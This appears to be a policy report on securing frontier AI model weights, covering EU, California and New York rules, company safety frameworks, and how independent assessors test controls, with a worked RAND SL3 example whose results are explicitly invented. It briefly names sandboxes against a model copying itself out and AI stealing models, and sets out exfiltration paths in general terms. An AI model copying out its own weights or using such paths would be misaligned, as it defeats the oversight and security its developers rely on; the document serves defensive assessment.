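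| Insiders | Background checks, training, sandboxes that stop a model copying itself out, checks of training data for tampering |
| Assurance | Authorised attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, tests of staff integrity, a team that responds to alerts |

A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and it can phase the measures in as its models become more capable, but it must still have controls. The requirements are weakest on the supply chain. The main measure against malicious code is regular software updates, and updating is how many users got the tampered versions of LiteLLM. The list includes no specific measures for checking outside packages or limiting what vendors' keys can do.

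The insider rules are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. The Code requires background checks on much the same people, so its drafters presumably considered them a threat. Anthropic may have given the EU a broader security goal than the one it publishes.

The Code's security rules exempt a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The exemption has covered far more models since Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a year after the Commission published the Code in July 2025. If open models stay about four months behind the frontier, the rules may cover a typical frontier model for only about that long. The rules include no method for comparing models, so a company could claim the exemption for a model that is weaker overall than an open one but better at hacking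 than any open model.

### What the Code requires from outsiders

The Code requires regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and then only "as appropriate", so a company with a large security team can decide that it doesn't need them. The Code is much stricter about having outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities than about having them test whether someone could steal it. Qualified outsiders must take part in testing those abilities unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or the company has searched early and found nobody suitable.

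The Code places a much stronger duty on companies to describe their security. By the time a company puts a model on the market, it normally has to give the European AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report that sets out its security goal, all its security measures and how they meet that goal, including how far they match relevant guidance such as RAND's 2024 study. The company also has to include any outside security reviews it has, as far as confidentiality agreements allow.

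The AI Office gets this report without redactions unless national security law requires them, so it should be able to read about exceptions like those Anthropic redacted in its public risk report. The public has no right to the unredacted report, so outsiders depend on the AI Office to notice a weak explanation and act on it.

The Code's drafters doubted that the AI Office had enough people for this work. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff and urged the Commission to pay technical experts more and hire them faster. They had assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk, and the drafters warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years.

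### The first enforcement of the EU rules

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). An implementing regulation that entered into force on 10 August covers how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The EU can therefore order an outside examination of a model even if the provider considers it unnecessary.

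The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

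In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents that summer in which their models broke into outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal probes that month.

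The case may depend on whether the Act applies to a model in testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. But under the Commission's guidelines, which METR quotes in its template, a model's life starts with its main training run, and companies must manage its risks continuously from then on.

The answer also matters for weight security. If the exemption covers everything a company does before release, the legal duty to protect a model might begin only when the company starts selling it, and a thief would probably gain the most from stealing it before then. The Code covers development, but a voluntary commitment can't extend the Commission's power to impose fines.

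### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

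The law sets no minimum for either. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) points out that a company has to describe its practices and follow its own plan, but the plan can be weak. A company could apparently comply by writing that it rarely uses outside assessors. When it releases a new model, it must also publish how much outside evaluators were involved, so customers can at least see when none were.

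California can fine companies up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This makes detailed promises riskier than vague ones. A company that promises to check access rights every month breaks the law if it misses a check, but it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate access controls". The maximum fine is also small compared with the EU's, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in annual sales.

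SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company follows its framework. An employee who knows that a published control doesn't exist therefore has a violation to report. Companies may redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why. Delaney and colleagues recommend describing controls on insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could help a dishonest employee plan a theft.

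The rules differ more on reporting thefts than on describing controls. SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, but a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied a model and no one was hurt, that clause would not require the developer to tell California. The EU Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, whether or not it has injured anyone.

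New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's approach, and Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws' texts as substantially identical. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's.

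| Rule | Duty to have a control | Duty to describe it | Duty to have it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, "adequate" cybersecurity | To the AI Office | None in advance, but the Commission can evaluate the model |
| EU Code, for signatories | Yes, the listed measures or equivalents | To the AI Office, almost without redactions | By outsiders only if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
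| SB 53 | Only what the company's framework promises | To the public, with redactions | None, but the company has to describe its use of third parties |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California |

### Bills in the US Congress

No federal law imposes comparable duties on AI developers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

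Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see whether a company follows its own access rules, but they would also be insiders, so the company would have to protect the weights from them too. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even quick passage would change little before mid-2028.

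### What the companies have promised

Companies wrote policies on securing their models before any of these laws applied. The table compares five of them as they stood in autumn 2025: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Company | Trigger | Attacker named | Standard | If the company falls short |
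|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A model that could seriously help people make weapons of mass destruction, or speed up AI research | Most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | Its own ASL-3 | Use equally strong interim measures or, failing that, delete the weights |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Malicious people inside or outside the company | Its own "High" standard | Don't release the model |
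| Google DeepMind | Critical capability levels, set separately for each danger | Those in the matching RAND level | Between RAND's SL2 and SL4 | No fixed consequence, as the levels are recommendations |
| Meta | "High" or "Critical" risk | None in particular | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft | Don't release at "High"; stop development at "Critical" |
| xAI | None | A "motivated non-state actor" | Enough security to prevent theft by that attacker | None stated |

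Google DeepMind's standard is the easiest for an outsider to interpret because RAND published definitions of each level. Google DeepMind recommended SL4, the most demanding level in the table, for a model that could fully automate AI research. But it wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic's standard was lower, but the company committed to it and set a severe penalty for failure. Meta promised protection at "Critical" only as far as it was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it could cite cost to justify almost any gap.

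xAI's promise is the shortest but in one respect the strongest. It applied to the company's critical model information whatever the model could do, so xAI didn't need to detect a dangerous ability before protecting the weights. The policy gave an outsider little with which to judge whether the company had kept the promise.

Some commitments have weakened. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that holding back would reduce the danger less if an equally dangerous model were already available. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

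In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic activated ASL-3, it widened the standard's exceptions to include sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it made a much larger change by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest protections alone.

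The argument about competitors is more convincing for releases than for weight security. If a rival already sells a dangerous model, withholding a similar one may achieve little. But protecting a better model is still useful when a rival's security is poor, because stealing it would give a thief capabilities that the rival's model lacks. Competition could justify weaker security only if stronger security slowed research so much that the developer fell behind.

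A company doesn't necessarily violate California's SB 53 by dropping a promise from its own policy. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework is therefore the better starting point for finding out what California can enforce, even though the scaling policy gets most of the public attention.

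### How a study scored the policies

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent (Cohere) to 34 percent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 percent.

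Security affects two parts of the score. Under "risk analysis and evaluation", a policy should state the measurable level of security a model must have once it reaches each danger threshold. The median score for this part was 17 percent. Under "risk treatment", a policy should set out the protective measures themselves, including those that prevent theft. The median for this part was 21 percent. Both parts also cover other matters, such as filters against misuse, so neither figure measures weight security alone.

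Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may partly reflect how new the field is. To see what was already achievable, they combined the best score that any company had earned on each criterion. The combined score was 54 percent for risk treatment and 39 percent for risk analysis and evaluation. Companies could therefore improve their lists of measures a good deal by copying one another, but this would help less with thresholds, because no company had written very good ones.

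The scores are based on companies' written policies rather than their actions, so a company with excellent security would score badly if its policy was vague, and a company could score well while breaking detailed promises. The criteria also give more credit for including a commitment than for its quality. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can hold a company to its commitments than of whether a thief could get in. Its findings on accountability are discouraging, since many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, and seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

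Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. The newer rules partly address this. The EU Code requires companies to record how and why they changed their frameworks, and SB 53 requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but neither requires the reasons to be good.

Anthropic's leading score is for an earlier version of its policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. The new version might lose points for dropping the pause commitment and the fixed lists of controls, but it might gain some for the regular risk reports, which revealed many of the weaknesses that outsiders now criticise.

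## How does an independent assessor judge whether controls suit the threat?

A company's published policy shows what it has promised, and a description of its controls shows what it has installed. An outsider can't tell from either whether a thief could reach the weights. An independent assessor, a person or body outside the company that examines its security and reports a judgement, tries to find out. The work has five steps:

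1. Name the asset and the attacker.
2. Trace the paths by which that attacker could reach the asset.
3. Find the controls that should block each path.
4. Test whether those controls work.
5. Judge what risk remains.

### A company that claims SL3

Suppose a company has a model with two terabytes of weights and says it protects them to RAND's SL3. By claiming SL3, the company has already specified the attackers it must defend against, a crime syndicate or an employee with access.

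Under the definition, such a system "likely" stops them. The definition gives no probability, so the assessor and the company need to agree on one before testing starts. If "likely" means that nine out of ten operations fail, the company has more than a 50% chance of losing its weights by the seventh attempt.

The company lists four places where it keeps the weights. The assessor searches the storage systems for other files about the same size as the weights, asks engineers how they ran their latest experiments, and finds a fifth copy on a research cluster that the company had meant to retire.

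RAND's catalogue of attack vectors is a good checklist for tracing paths. RAND's experts considered eight of the vectors infeasible for syndicates and insiders but feasible for states, so an SL3 assessment can set those eight aside. The table gives five of the remaining paths, with invented results. For safety, the testers try to steal a file of random numbers instead of the real weights.

| Path | Controls that should block it | Test | Result |
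|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal takes over an engineer's laptop | Second approval, approved devices | Testers start with a working laptop and login | Blocked at the second approval |
| A malicious package runs in a program that loads the weights | Few outside packages, no unapproved connections | Testers plant a harmless package | It reads the file but can't send it out |
| A researcher misuses permitted access | A monthly limit on data taken out | Testers use a researcher's account | The limit holds |
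| An administrator turns off the approval rule | Second approval for rule changes | Testers try every emergency override | Blocked, and staff respond within minutes |
| Someone finds the fifth copy | None | Testers try an old service account | They copy the file |

The fifth path defeats the claim, because a thief needs only one. An average score would hide this, since four of the five attempts failed. RAND similarly warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. The company can delete the copy in an afternoon, but the assessor should also ask why the copy was missing from the inventory, because the same mistake may have left out others.

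The second path is also a problem, although nothing got out. SL3 requires two independent security layers, each of which should hold even if an attacker completely defeats the other. Testers have to try each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of either one as a security failure of the whole system. If the company relies on one layer to keep hostile code away from the weights and another to stop data leaving, the first layer has failed. This rule is strict, but a syndicate with a zero-day might get through the second layer.

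The assessor has to calculate whether the limit in the third path is low enough. In RAND's example, perhaps 50 approved researchers could each take out one gigabyte a month. One dishonest researcher would then need 2,000 months to remove two terabytes of weights. But RAND also advises assuming the weights are at least ten times smaller than they are, because a thief can compress them or take only part of them. At a tenth of the size, one account would need about 17 years, but all 50 together would need only four months, which a syndicate could manage.

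The assessor should therefore also look for a cap on the total. RAND suggests a yearly cap of less than 1 percent of the weights' size, which here means less than 20 gigabytes. Fifty full allowances would add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so the company can't adopt both of RAND's examples unchanged.

After repairs and a second round of tests, the assessor might conclude that the company would probably stop a syndicate or a dishonest employee. That conclusion holds only if the inventory is complete and the configuration stays the same. If the company's cloud host refused to allow tests of its own administrators' access, the assessor has to say so, because those administrators may still be able to reach the weights.

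### What each method can show

An assessor rarely does all of this from scratch, because companies already pay for audits and tests.

| Method | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 audit | The company's stated controls worked over several months | Whether they would stop a particular attacker |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company manages security risks systematically within a stated scope | Anything outside the scope, and whether the chosen controls are strong enough |
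| Penetration test | These testers found no serious way in under their rules and deadline | What others might find with more time |
| Exercise imitating a named attacker | Staff noticed and stopped a realistic attack | Other attackers, and methods the testers may not use |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders report few serious flaws in the systems they can reach | Internal systems, and flaws that finders keep or sell |
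| Review of incidents | The company noticed past failures quickly and fixed their causes | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| Assessment without access | The company has made specific, credible promises | Whether it keeps them |

A penetration test usually looks for as many weaknesses as possible in an agreed set of systems, often with the security team's knowledge. In an exercise that imitates a named attacker, the testers use that attacker's methods to pursue one goal, such as copying the weights. Most of the security staff don't know about the test, so it shows whether anyone responds to the alarms. Central banks have published rules for such exercises at financial firms, including CBEST in the UK and TIBER-EU in the EU.

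For SL3, RAND asks for a highly capable outside team with substantial funding, the system's design and code, and employee credentials. An insider already has credentials, and a patient syndicate may learn the design over several months. Without this access, testers with a few weeks would spend most of them finding out what a real attacker would already know.

Incident reviews take little effort and reveal failures without a tester having to imagine them first, such as Google's slow discovery of Linwei Ding's uploads or LiteLLM's uncancelled master key. An assessor can read the internal reports, check whether the company made the promised repairs, and ask who noticed each problem first. If outsiders usually did, the company's monitoring is probably weak.

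People without access can still compare companies' published plans. AI Lab Watch judged such plans against RAND's SL3 and SL4, and a review panel graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). These comparisons put pressure on companies that publish little.

### How a valid certificate can miss the threat

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2, an audit standard for service companies, in 2011. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a report includes management's assertion about its controls and an accountant's opinion on them. Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* explains that a Type 1 report covers the controls' design at one point in time, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over 6 to 18 months.

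The auditor measures the controls against the company's own commitments. According to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022), the question is whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company met its service commitments and system requirements. The AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) likewise relates the controls to the company's objectives. A company may have promised customers that it would keep their data private and its service running, without promising anyone that it would stop a crime syndicate from copying its model.

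ISO 27001, an international standard, has a similar gap. The company defines the scope, assesses its own risks and chooses controls to address them, and a certification body checks that it does this properly. If the company decides not to address the risk from foreign intelligence services, it can still get the certificate.

A control may require managers to review everyone's access to the weights each quarter. An auditor samples the reviews, finds that managers completed all of them on time, and correctly reports that the control works. But the managers may have approved access for 300 people. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, at most 100 people could run their own code on the weights with an output limit, 50 could use the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 could copy them.

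The audit may also cover the wrong systems, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call a "boundary mismatch" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A company can protect the service it sells with strong logins and careful monitoring while leaving its training machines and weight storage much more exposed. An audit of the service alone would be accurate but would not assess the security of the weights, the company's most valuable asset.

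Some certificates are not valid. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* describes a supplier that had written its own "SOC 2" report, which listed controls but had no auditor's opinion.

The audits are still useful. A company that can't show that it removes former employees' accounts is unlikely to stop a syndicate, so failing an audit is strong evidence against an SL3 claim, though passing one is only weak evidence for it.

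### What ten failed break-ins prove

A successful break-in proves that a path exists. Failed attempts are much harder to interpret. Suppose ten independent teams, each as capable as the attacker the company fears, try to steal the weights and all fail. If each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about one time in twenty. The tests therefore can't rule out a success rate of 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. For *n* failed attempts, the limit is

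highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Failed attempts | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Nobody can establish a low success rate by repeating full break-ins. If each exercise took three months, 59 of them in a row would take almost 15 years, and the company would have replaced most of the system by then.

Real tests usually provide even weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the attempts aren't independent. If the same team tries ten times with the same tools, the last nine attempts add little information, and the true limit may be closer to the 95 percent for a single attempt. Hiring a second team with a different background is probably more useful than extending the first team's contract.

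Testing the layers separately gives more information for the same effort, provided the layers fail independently. If two layers each withstand ten attempts, an attacker's success rate against each is at most 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Multiplying the two limits shows that an attacker would get through both layers at most about 7 percent of the time. Confidence in that figure is about 90 percent, because both separate limits have to hold. At the same 90 percent confidence, twenty failed attempts on the whole system would give a limit of about 11 percent. If one administrator's account can open both layers, they are not independent, and multiplying the two limits is a mistake.

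Assessors have to combine tests with reasoning about the design. For example, if the machines that hold the weights have no internet connection, an assessor can verify that directly and rule out the attacks that need one without trying each of them.

### Why such tests don't sample a state attacker

The calculation applies only to attackers like those who took part in the test. Hiring more commercial testers doesn't extend it to a state's intelligence service, which is a different kind of attacker.

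Part of the difference is scale, because the largest state operations in RAND's scheme have up to a thousand times a crime syndicate's budget. A state can also reuse tools it has already built. RAND notes that one more operation costs such an attacker far less than developing the tools did, so the market price of a single zero-day is a poor guide to the cost of an attack.

Testers also have to obey the law, so they can't threaten an engineer's parents, bribe a supplier's staff or place an agent in the company for three years. They may not know some of the methods states use, because most top-level state operations stay secret.

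Brundage and colleagues write that if testers get in easily, a real attacker with similar skill probably could too, but even if testers who realistically imitate a state fail, a real state might still succeed.

An assessor can partly get around this by assuming that the attacker has already succeeded at the steps nobody can test. The company gives the testers control of a server, as if they had used an unknown flaw, or an administrator's account, as if somebody had blackmailed her. The test then shows what the remaining layers would do, but not how likely a state is to get that far. The assessor also has to choose which components to assume are compromised. For SL4, RAND wants testers with a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services, partly because they are more likely to choose those components well.

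### Who pays and who sets the scope

In most industries, companies hire and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to keep auditing and consulting strictly apart and to avoid depending on any one client.

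Other professions often consider a client too important to a firm once it provides 10 or 15 percent of the firm's income. That limit is hard to apply to AI auditors because there are so few frontier developers. An auditor that worked only for six of them, in equal amounts, would get almost 17 percent of its income from each. To depend less on each developer, the auditor could take on other work, or a common fund or an insurer could pay it. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026.

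Control over access can matter as much as money to an assessor's independence. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the two companies might not let the UK's AI Security Institute test new models. The institute is a public body and doesn't need their fees, but it needs their cooperation. Its tests mostly concern what models can do. An assessor of weight security depends even more on cooperation, because an outsider can't examine a company's internal network without permission.

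The company can also influence the result by limiting the scope. In the SL3 example, if it had asked the assessor to leave out research clusters because they were due for retirement, the assessment would have missed the fifth copy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and widen the scope as they learn more. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

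Competent assessors are scarce, and many have ties to the companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI at specialist organisations. Many more people do ordinary security testing, but few of them have worked with systems that train and run frontier models, and many of those with that experience hold shares in a developer. The proposed compromise would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the audited company and require others on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees could take narrow technical roles.

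A company's own auditors have better access and can work all year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists weight protection among the things they could examine, and considers teams of employees, outside specialists or both. Such a team could have found the fifth copy months earlier. But its members' careers depend on the company, so outsiders have less reason to rely on its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues point to Boeing, which certified 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

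### Keeping secrets while publishing results

An assessor who learns how to steal a model becomes a target. The assessor's working papers may describe every weakness in one place, which would save a thief months of work. The company can reduce this risk by having assessors work on its premises or on monitored devices, and by dividing the work so that few of them see the whole system.

Secrecy agreements can hide findings that would embarrass the company as well as details that would help thieves. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the executives concerned and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary of the scope, conclusions and level of confidence, and the auditor would confirm that the summary is fair.

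A useful summary of a weight-security claim would name the attackers considered, the systems left out, the dates of the tests and whoever paid for them. These details wouldn't help a thief much, but a rating is hard to interpret without them. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the two companies' reported ratings to two unnamed people, and readers can't tell which systems the reviewers tested or how.

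### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal so far for making such assessments routine. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the founder of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour and social harms as well as information security, and it calls for auditors to examine the whole company instead of a single model.

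It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Rough cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | Internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems in areas not sampled, sophisticated fraud |
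| AAL-3 | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Deception that also compromises the monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Full access, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

These assurance levels describe how well somebody has checked a company's protection, while RAND's security levels describe how strong that protection is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with great confidence, that a company has reached only SL2.

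Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in the first half of 2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, if companies and funders invested heavily and soon. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at AAL-1.

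An AAL-1 audit would be weak evidence for an SL3 claim, because the auditor mostly examines one AI system and trusts the company's statements about everything else. AAL-2 can reveal basic failures of security controls. Auditors would directly verify all the important parts of a company's information security only at AAL-3. A company could get a favourable AAL-1 report even if nobody had looked for a forgotten copy of its weights, so it would still need a specialised security assessment. The proposal allows for this by letting a lead auditor bring in penetration testers and requiring that the auditor see their findings.

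Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want it to lapse automatically when the facts behind it change. For weight security, a new data centre or a new way of reading the weights would be a sensible trigger.

### Objections to the proposal

Regular audits may become a box-ticking routine in which companies learn to satisfy the auditor instead of stopping thieves. To counter this, Brundage and colleagues propose a body to "audit the auditors", with the power to withdraw their accreditation. They model it on the US board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Enron scandal, but acknowledge that this board's inspections have repeatedly found superficial, box-ticking audits. Such a body probably can't prevent most bad audits, though it can expose them afterwards.

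Requiring audits before there are enough auditors could also lead to bad audits. To avoid this, the proposal recommends training and accrediting people, including academics, and raising the requirements gradually. This approach is sensible for an industry that changes slowly, but AI may be changing too quickly for it.

Auditors may also avoid the companies that most need them, because an auditor paid $500,000 could be sued over a theft that caused billions of dollars in damage. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Protection that is too broad would also shield careless auditors.

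The industry holds that much of the necessary practice already exists. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that frontier AI's new capabilities do not require new security practices, and listed penetration tests, reviews and access controls among the foundations. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues agree that ordinary security auditing is mature, but they consider methods for assessing the protection of model weights far less developed.

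The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because every test in the SL3 example uses familiar techniques. In ordinary audits, assessors are not instructed to use those techniques against the weights as a named attacker would, but existing security firms could follow that instruction without waiting for a new profession to develop.

The proposal's supporters have interests of their own. Some of the people who wrote it work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders and reports donations from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage, the institute's founder, says that AVERI isn't trying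 to become the auditor itself, which removes the most direct conflict of interest.

Deliberate deception is the hardest problem to solve. Financial auditors have a poor record of detecting fraud, and Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 and AAL-2 would probably miss it. This may matter less for weight security than for financial accounts, because a company that hides a weakness from its assessor also leaves that weakness open to thieves. The company therefore has some reason to be honest in private, but much less reason to be honest in public, especially if customers or regulators will act on the result.

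## What have outside assessments found?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. These reviews are the most direct outside judgement of how well the two companies protect their weights, but they are unpublished. Two break-ins by security startups earlier that year provide firmer evidence, but they involved other systems.

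### The ratings in the Financial Times

The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says Reuters could not independently verify the story and neither company immediately responded to its request for comment. By these ratings, neither company can count on stopping an attack by a state, and at least one may not reliably stop the crime syndicates and insiders that SL3 covers.

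Retellings of the story differ slightly. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts the companies "at or below" SL3 in the article but "below" it in the summary. Even Reuters' wording, "at or just below", is ambiguous. One company might be at SL3 and the other below it, or both might meet most of the requirements and miss a few. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, seems to take the second view. She told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

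RAND's scale has no half levels, and describing security as "just below" a level may sound more reassuring than it should, because one missing measure may be enough to let a thief in.

Anthropic disputed how the newspaper described the assessments. According to Faisal, the company said that RAND had conducted them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. If so, RAND both wrote the scale and did the rating, and had to rely on outside information such as published reports, known incidents and perhaps conversations with staff. Anthropic was speaking only about its own systems, so RAND may have seen more of OpenAI's.

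The objection is serious because much of what separates SL2 from SL3 can't be seen from outside. An assessor without access can't count the people who are able to copy the weights, test two layers of defence separately or search for forgotten copies. But lack of access weakens a favourable finding more than an unfavourable one, because a single admitted gap can show that a company falls short of SL3, while showing that it reaches SL3 requires checking every path. If RAND had no access, the "at" in "at or just below" is less certain than the "below". Inside access might have revealed strong controls that Anthropic doesn't disclose, or a forgotten copy of the weights.

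Anthropic's own August risk report is consistent with the reviews on state attackers. According to Faisal, the company wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, and it places the most capable state attackers out of scope. The report only partly matches the reviews on SL3. Anthropic also excludes sophisticated insiders, so it does not claim to meet all of SL3, which is close to what Rosen said. Neither the ratings nor the August report shows whether Anthropic can stop the criminal groups it aims to stop.

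On the day the story appeared, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems so they could assess models' capabilities and safety measures. If Anthropic gave an assessor of weight security the same access, its objection to the RAND reviews would soon be out of date.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, saw a mismatch between what the laboratories say about the dangers of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. She may well be right, but she was judging their effort, and a company can spend heavily on security and still leave an old service account active.

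### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

Harjas (2026) writes in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the cybersecurity startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. Tom's Hardware, which Harjas cites, reported that the intruders used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal codebase and opened a harmless pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it takes effect) to prove they had access.

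The case became widely known in September. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the break-in as part of a bug-hunting programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for and report weaknesses. The headline is a little misleading, because access to employees' accounts and source code is different from access to ChatGPT's customers or the model behind it.

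Access to a developer's code is serious because the code can contain the training techniques that RAND's specialists found so hard to guard, and an intruder can read it without moving terabytes of data. How much Hacktron could have learned depends on how OpenAI divides access to its code. If each engineer can see only the projects they work on, two accounts would expose a small part of it.

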